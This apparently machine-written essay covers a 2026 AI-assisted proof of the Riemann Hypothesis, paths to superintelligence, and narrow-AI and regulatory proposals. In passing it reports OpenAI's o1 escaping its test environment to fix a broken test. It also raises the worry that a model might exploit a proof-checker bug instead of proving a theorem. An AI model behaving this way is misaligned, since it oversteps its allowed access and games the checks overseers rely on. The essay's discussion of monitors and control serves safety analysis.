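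Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that OpenAI wrote its results in full in Lean. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced related results with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Their work built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Buckmaster and Alpöge had Lean proofs for three results and held back a fourth because they had not finished checking it. The fact that two groups announced results on the same day suggests that human work had already brought the problem close to a solution.

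In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. (Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* counts 706 significant results.) Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. In *After the heroes* (2026), McBurnett describes downloading all the formal proofs and confirming that they were internally consistent, without understanding any of them. Anyone with a computer can now run this check, but it doesn't show which results matter.

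### The Riemann Hypothesis

For numbers s greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function is zero only where the real part is 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes below a million, and the actual number is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error in this estimate never grows much faster than the square root of the limit below which the primes are counted.

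Claude had already failed at this problem once. According to Anthropic, that attempt produced a different result about the zeta function. Claude recommended that a human number theorist check the result, and Alpöge and a colleague did. Then, on 20 November, Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, and said that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that number theorists had examined. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement, and not something easier under the same name. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted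 it.

A bug in a checker could still let a false proof through. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs that year, and that some people worried a model might exploit one to avoid proving a theorem. He had not seen a model try this unless asked to. His own checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, and it accepted Alpöge's proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Alpöge's proof also covers a generalised version of the Riemann hypothesis for one family of functions, Dirichlet L-functions, but not for the wider families that mathematicians care about.

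The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved two days after the announcement. Its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. But little doubt remains that the solution is correct.

How Alpöge and Claude divided the work is much less certain. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* gives Alpöge's account. He built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier setting. That proof relies on a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he isn't yet an expert in those parts. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann hypothesis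 been solved?*, compared the two to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Nearly everything known about the division of work comes from Alpöge, whose employer sells Claude, though the proof's validity doesn't depend on his account.

Few people had expected it so soon. Understanding AI reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and that expert forecasters gave a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

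News of a rival proof came out the same day. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on the problem for almost twelve years without AI and released an incomplete draft of more than 900 pages. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised his doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps, but Masullo says it is not ready to submit. If the draft is correct, a person could prove the hypothesis too, and Claude's advantage was mainly speed. The work with Claude took roughly six weeks, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

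Some critics deny that the Lean code is a proof in the sense that matters. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people must be able to share and understand a proof. Alpöge's machine-written draft runs to more than 250,000 pages. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who has long promoted Lean: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". This may change fairly soon, since Luke Sernau and collaborators have already produced a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. The objection is a good reason not to claim that AI has taken over mathematics. But the ceiling argument also implied that a model trained on human text could not reach a result before people did, and that implication was wrong.

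### The abstraction barrier

The hypothesis came from a person, and according to Alpöge, so did the method that Claude extended. Genewein and colleagues raise the possibility that models face an "abstraction barrier", meaning they could recombine human concepts indefinitely without ever forming fundamentally new ones. Such models might answer every question that people know how to ask and still miss the ideas that would lead to better questions.

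In their thought experiment, a model is trained only on text from before Isaac Newton. It could read Johannes Kepler on planetary orbits and Galileo on falling bodies. Would it ever work out that one force governs both? Predicting text from that period doesn't require the idea, because none of its writers had it yet. The model might even learn that such an idea is unlikely, since the writers it imitates would have found it strange.

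Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, conclude that a perfect imitator takes over human concepts and needs evidence from outside language to show that a new concept fits the world better than the old ones. They recommend commercial supply chains as a source of such evidence, because a payment either clears or doesn't. They work for Alibaba, which runs supply chains, and data of this kind seems unlikely to lead to a concept like gravity. Their more general point still seems right, since Newton had measurements to explain as well as books to read.

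Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, suggests another reason for a barrier. People can absorb and share very little information compared with what their brains process, so they have to compress what they know into a few powerful ideas. A machine that can exchange whole libraries in seconds has less need to do this. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human data seem to understand and use human abstractions, but they leave open whether this is enough to overcome the barrier. Vafa and colleagues' experiments with planetary orbits give Lawrence's argument some support. Their network predicted orbits almost perfectly but showed no sign of having learned Newton's law, because it could predict well without it.

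The line between a new concept and a new combination of old ones is not very clear, however. In 1645 the astronomer Ismaël Boulliau wrote that if the Sun did exert a force on the planets, it should weaken with the square of the distance. He didn't believe in the force, but part of Newton's law was in print four decades before the *Principia*. Much of Newton's work was putting such pieces together and working out the consequences.

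Researchers have begun to train models on old text, although none of the experiments is yet a real test of the barrier. A group at the University of Zurich built Ranke-4B, a family of models, mainly to help historians explore how people of the time thought. Its earliest version was trained on nothing written after 1913. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained a larger model, talkie, on English text from before 1931 and gave it examples of Python, a programming language from the 1990s. It managed a few very simple programs, most of them small changes to the examples. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting letters, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. It had learned something absent from its training text, but the people who wrote the prompt supplied the new concept.

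A model limited to the seventeenth century would also have far too little training data. Modern models train on trillions of tokens, and the surviving books from before Newton would provide only a tiny fraction of that. If such a model failed to discover gravity, nobody could tell whether there was a barrier to going beyond its training text or the model was just weak. If it succeeded, researchers would have to make sure that no later text had leaked into the training data through modern introductions or wrongly dated scans.

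The Riemann proof may be better evidence. Tao told Patel in March that mathematicians valued the problem partly because they expected a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. New mathematics would be evidence against the barrier, while a new connection might be a very sophisticated recombination of existing ideas. Nobody knows yet which of these the proof's 17 million lines contain. Understanding AI notes that the proof is still too long and rough for mathematicians to judge whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

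### Fields without quick checks

Even if there is no such barrier, success in mathematics may not carry over to other work. Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That category is large but leaves out a lot of work. Understanding AI describes hypothetical models that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

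Results in theoretical physics are harder to verify than mathematical proofs. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works for OpenAI, posted an 83-page paper he had written with help from GPT-6 Astra. It proposes a quantum theory of gravity in empty space. VentureBeat reports that the paper recovers a known formula for the entropy of black holes, but that physicists still dispute the theory and nobody has verified it. Lean could check the algebra but not whether gravity behaves as the theory describes, and an experiment that could test this may be decades away.

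Even in mathematics, the check covers only part of the work. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released Lean proofs that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, differ in difficulty. According to Anthropic's paper, which Claude wrote, only AI readers had judged whether the formal statements matched the original conjecture. Choosing a good formal statement takes judgment, as does deciding whether a theorem is interesting.

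Work in most professions, like the physics paper, is harder to check than the Riemann proof. A doctor may learn in a week whether a treatment worked, but a town planner may wait twenty years and then disagree with colleagues about the result. Hu and colleagues found that practice in mathematics and programming didn't reliably improve a model's answers about law, finance or medicine. In these fields, a model can still benefit from its speed and from combining what many people know. But it lacks the steady feedback on its attempts that helped it surpass people elsewhere, and progress may depend on how quickly real-world results arrive.

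### Four routes to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to superintelligence, which could all be in use at once.

The most familiar route is scaling. Each year, chips provide about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on them has grown about 2.5 times, and algorithms need about a third as much computation to reach the same result. Together, these increase "effective compute" roughly tenfold a year, which would mean a factor of ten billion over ten years. Ability would not necessarily grow in proportion, and diminishing returns could make progress slow even with this much more compute.

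A paradigm shift would mean a new kind of system, such as those LeCun and Sutton hope to build. Superintelligence could also come from a large collective of AGIs, even if none were much cleverer than a person, just as a company can build an aircraft that no employee could design alone. Exact copies would share a goal and a memory, which might spare them much of the effort people spend on meetings and contracts.

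The last pathway is recursive improvement, in which AI systems do AI research and so help to produce better AI systems. This is the strongest reason to take language models seriously, even for someone who thinks they are a dead end. Without becoming superintelligent themselves, they only have to become good enough researchers to find a method that leads to superintelligence, whether it is a JEPA, an agent that learns from experience or something nobody has thought of.

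Language models are fairly well suited to AI research, because much of it is programming, and a computer can measure within hours whether a change lowers the loss of a small model or makes training faster. Other parts are harder to test. An idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and finding out can take months and a large share of a laboratory's chips. A paradigm shift would have to start with a whole research direction, and nobody has a quick test for whether one is promising.

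Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led what. The company also reports no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, which is compatible with the estimate. If the tasks Claude leads had once taken 26 percent of everyone's time and now took none, research and development would go only about 1.35 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 74 percent. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly.

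Whether the loop eventually feeds on itself depends on a race between better researchers and harder problems. A simple model of it is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{p}$$

where A is the level of AI, c is a constant and p measures how strongly AI speeds up its own improvement. If p is 1, growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time. If p is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, because the remaining discoveries get harder faster than AI gets better at making them. If p is greater than 1, the doublings come faster and faster. Suppose the first takes twelve months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before. The total time for any number of doublings is then less than 48 months, and the equation predicts infinite growth at the end of them.

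Nothing physical grows without limit, so Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S shape long before that point. Chips take time to make, and some experiments can't go faster however clever the experimenter is. But the curve could rise a long way before it flattens. They also warn that the growth rates are hard to tell apart at the beginning, when a loop about to accelerate looks much like one about to stall.

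## Could narrow AI deliver the benefits without general AI?

If a self-accelerating loop looks ordinary at first, a society that waits for clear signs of danger may wait too long. Some researchers therefore want developers to stop before superintelligence, or in some proposals before AGI, and to get the benefits of AI from specialist systems and other tools that people control. Some proposals limit the range of tasks a system can do, while others allow broad knowledge but limit the system's freedom to act.

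### Why narrow systems might be safer

A chess engine can only output moves, so the worst it can do is lose. Its developers can specify exactly what it should do and test it on millions of positions. A program that calculates drug doses could kill someone, but it takes only a few inputs, such as age, weight and kidney function, and a hospital can check its answers across the whole range of patients. Nobody can test an assistant that reads email, spends money and writes software that thoroughly, because its users will keep giving it jobs that no tester thought of. The dose calculator also has no information about computer security or the people who run it, so it couldn't plan to stop them from switching it off.

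None of this helps against people who want to cause harm. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had changed their drug-design software to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers didn't make any of them. In 2025 researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used models trained on genomes to design whole viruses that infect bacteria. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 worked in the laboratory. The models' developers had excluded viruses that infect people, other animals and plants from the training data because the same method might otherwise help someone design a pathogen.

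These programs were narrow by any definition. A policy that favours specialist systems would still have to treat some specialities as dangerous in themselves.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) objected to the assumption that very capable AI must be a single agent with its own goals. He proposed "Comprehensive AI Services" instead. According to LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)*, a service delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. In Drexler's example, a translation service takes in one text, returns another and stops. Broad knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology may improve its translations, but does not give it any goal beyond translating.

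The services become comprehensive because some of them build new ones. If a user asks for something that no existing service can do, development services work out what the user wants, build a system for it, test it and monitor it in use. This way, AI can improve AI very quickly without any system rewriting itself. Each finished system stays fixed, so its developers can test it thoroughly before release. They can also have separate systems compete to propose designs and find faults in them.

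Something has to send each request to the right service. Drexler suggests describing tasks and services as long lists of numbers, as neural networks already do with words and images, and looking for the closest match. A common measure of closeness is

$$\cos(t,s) = \frac{t\cdot s}{\lVert t\rVert\,\lVert s\rVert}$$

where t describes the task and s the service. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. A task with no service nearby marks a gap for the development services to fill.

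Drexler claims that a collection of bounded systems could do everything a general agent could, so nobody would need to build the agent. The collection as a whole would still have general ability. He says that the "C" in CAIS (Comprehensive AI Services) is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI.

OpenAI published GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. In a 2023 review, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas a single language model could translate, summarise and write code. He conceded that this weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build. He thought someone would probably build such an agent, but he still knew of no persuasive argument that it would be more useful or safer than a group of task-focused systems. Developers often adapt general models for narrow jobs,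 as Google did when it turned Gemma 3 into the medical model MedGemma, so many of today's specialised models would not exist without a general model to start from.

### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, would let developers build general models within limits. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised in 2025), he objects to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, a combination he calls AGI. In the chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, he defines full AGI as doing essentially all cognitive work at least as well as top human experts, whereas Genewein and colleagues require only the level of the median human.

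A system with two of the three properties can still be very useful. A self-driving car is autonomous and good at its job, but narrow. A personal assistant can be general and autonomous but have only modest abilities. An "oracle" can be general and highly capable but only answer questions. Aguirre calls such systems "Tool AI" when people keep meaningful control of them. He wants developers of systems that act on their own to quantify the probability of failure and justify the figure, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields.

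He would discourage the full combination mainly through liability. In *How to not build AGI*, he proposes that a company building such a system should pay for any harm the system causes, even if the company was careful. Several companies could each be liable for the whole amount, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. A developer could instead qualify for ordinary liability, which depends on fault, by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

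Limits on computing power would be a backstop. Aguirre suggests starting with limits of 10<sup>27</sup> calculations for everything that goes into a model's output, about 3,000 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and 10<sup>20</sup> calculations a second for running a system. At two calculations per parameter for each token, a model with a trillion parameters could write 50 million tokens a second under the second limit, which would still permit a very large collective of AI workers. A fixed limit on training would also weaken over time. If the computation needed to get the same result falls to a third each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then after five years the same limit would allow models that would take 243 times as much computation to train today. Aguirre accepts that developers' progress could make lower limits necessary, or make computing power a poor guide altogether.

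### Scientist AI and humanist superintelligence

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build AI that is broad but has no goals. He and his colleagues described such a system, "Scientist AI", in the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to work on it. One part of the system would produce theories that might explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. The system would treat a sentence in its training data as something a person wrote, which may or may not be true, rather than learning to imitate it.

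Scientist AI could also supervise agents. Before an agent acted, it would estimate the chance of harm by averaging over all the theories T that might be true:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid a, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(\text{harm}\mid a, T)$$

Here a is the proposed action and D is the data. Suppose the risk is 1 percent under a theory with a 90 percent chance of being right, and 60 percent under a rival theory with a 10 percent chance. The weighted average is 6.9 percent. If the limit were 5 percent, Scientist AI would block the action, while a supervisor that considered only the likelier theory would allow it. This works only if the probabilities are good, and the 2025 paper was a research plan, with no large trained system to test. Scientist AI would also know about every field, so it would lack the safety that a chess engine gets from knowing nothing outside chess.

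Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposed "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025. Despite the name, it would consist of specialized systems that far exceed people at particular problems, such as medical diagnosis and clean energy, and that work within set limits instead of acting with a high degree of autonomy.

A narrow product can be built on a general model. In 2025, Microsoft tested medical software that had a language model play a panel of five doctors, who asked questions, ordered tests and settled on a diagnosis. With OpenAI's o3, the same model people used for programming, the software correctly diagnosed up to 85.5 percent of 304 difficult published cases. Experienced physicians averaged 20 percent, though they had to work without colleagues, reference books or AI.

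### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The statement is one sentence, given in full in the institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it "safely and controllably". Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that the statement, unlike the open letter of 2023, did not call for a temporary pause.

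The signatories did not ask for a ban on general-purpose models, or even on AGI at the level of an ordinary person. The institute's announcement says AI tools could help solve pressing problems, but the Statement doesn't say which systems to build instead. Someone could sign it and favour Drexler's services, Aguirre's tools, or a more careful route to superintelligence.

### Will tools become agents?

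In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that a world of tool AIs would be unstable, first for an economic reason. If a person has to approve every action, the person soon limits how fast the system can work, just as the work that people still do at Anthropic limits how much Claude can speed up the company's research. A competitor who removes the person has no such limit. People may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of engines, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Gwern says that by around 2007, human errors, even mouse slips, increasingly decided games.

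His other reason is that agents should be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run or how long to think can learn more from the same resources. An agent can also do whatever a tool does by giving an answer and taking no further action, so in principle it should never do worse. This argument assumes the agent has learned when not to act. It also compares the two only on the task they were given, leaving out any harm to other people.

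*Tools want to become agents* adds that a planning tool might itself recommend being turned into an agent. A user might ask for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI, so the best plan may be to let it do the work. The user could refuse, but would then have to settle for a plan that looked worse.

Developers have largely moved in the direction Gwern predicted. Language models began by completing text, and companies now sell language-model agents that browse the web and write software. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that laboratories make these agents because their users want them. It also predicts that training on harder problems will produce more agent-like behaviour, whether or not developers intend it. It cites the example of OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment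 to fix a broken test.

Still, the pressure varies from job to job. Spreadsheets, for example, have remained tools for decades. Drexler expects people to hand over tactical decisions, where speed is an advantage, much more readily than strategic ones, where mistakes are more serious and there is time to consider advice. Gwern acknowledges that regulation and fear of disasters can slow the change. Aguirre's liability rules are meant to slow it by making the faster system more expensive to own. Because the rules would work poorly if only some countries adopted them, he also wants an international agreement that starts with the United States and China.

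### When narrow services are connected

A group of narrow systems may also behave like a general agent. For example, a shop might use separate services to set prices, write advertisements and order stock, each with a bounded job. If the owner connects them in a loop that runs continuously to increase profit, the combined system has an open-ended goal that none of its parts has. Genewein and colleagues' idea that a collective of AGIs could become superintelligent relies on the same possibility, but with much more capable systems.

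Connecting narrow systems also weakens the argument that they are easy to test. A hundred services can interact in 4,950 pairs, and a fault might appear only when three or four services interact. Drexler himself wrote that connected services could develop risky behaviour that nobody intended, that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that good enough services would make it easier to build an AGI agent deliberately.

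Aguirre would control the connections, for example by limiting what each service can remember and whom it can communicate with, and by having independent systems check its work. He would also allow combinations of systems that are highly capable and general as a whole, if people can monitor the parts and keep strict control. That seems more realistic than banning connections, but the safety then comes mostly from the controls rather than from the narrowness of the parts. A court applying his liability rules would also have to decide where one system ends and the next begins, and companies would have a strong reason to present one system as several.

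### Does science need breadth?

AlphaFold is the strongest example in favor of narrow AI, because it transformed a scientific field without any competence outside it. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre claims that developers can probably train a narrow AI to outperform people at nearly any discrete, well-defined task. But biologists had already defined AlphaFold's task and collected its training data. With a disease whose cause is unknown, the hard part may be working out which narrow question to ask. Don Swanson was able to suggest fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome because he read two sets of papers that specialists had not connected.

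In *Engineering the future*, Aguirre replies that people can supply the breadth that narrow AI lacks. The world already has nuclear physicists and biologists, and better tools would make them more productive. He admits that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He argues that waiting is acceptable because a safe AGI built later would still benefit almost everyone, while an unsafe one could destroy civilisation. This argument is persuasive if the danger is large and waiting reduces it. But waiting is worse for the roughly 60 million people who die each year, many of whom need cures sooner.

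Drexler would say a system with broad knowledge can still do a bounded job. The Riemann proof fits this view fairly well. Claude was trained on far more than number theory, but according to Levent Alpöge, a person chose the problem and supplied the method that Claude extended. The proof is evidence that a general model can help with very hard science under human direction. A policy that allowed only models trained on a single domain would have ruled out that collaboration, while Aguirre's rules might have allowed it.

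### What the law restricts

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating generality directly, because its duties for general-purpose models depend on how many distinct tasks a model can do. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some large but narrow models, such as those built only to transcribe speech, to play games or to model the weather. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. If training a model takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, the law presumes that it poses a systemic risk, and its developer must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. Developers can avoid the duties by building narrower models, which resembles Aguirre's safe harbour, but the Act does not limit how general a model can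 be.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also mentions generality in its definition of a foundation model, but it too sets no limit on how general a model can be. It applies only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Their developers must report serious safety incidents, and the largest developers must also publish their safety plans.

In September 2025, the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that defines artificial superintelligence much as Aguirre does, as AI that combines long autonomous operation with human-level or better performance in most domains. The bill would require developers to submit advanced systems to government testing before release. This would restrict which systems reach the market, but it would not prohibit developers from combining these capabilities.

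Rules aimed at general models can miss dangerous narrow models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with this by requiring companies to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and lowering the threshold to 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The protein model ESM3, trained with about 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, was over the lower threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

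Medical-device law probably does more than any of these to keep AI products narrow. In the United States and the European Union, a manufacturer has to state what its device is for and provide evidence that it is safe and effective for that purpose. A manufacturer that claimed its program could diagnose everything would need evidence for every diagnosis, so it is much easier to get approval for a program that finds strokes on brain scans. But the law covers the product and its stated purpose, so a company can sell a narrow diagnostic program while offering the general model behind it as a chatbot.
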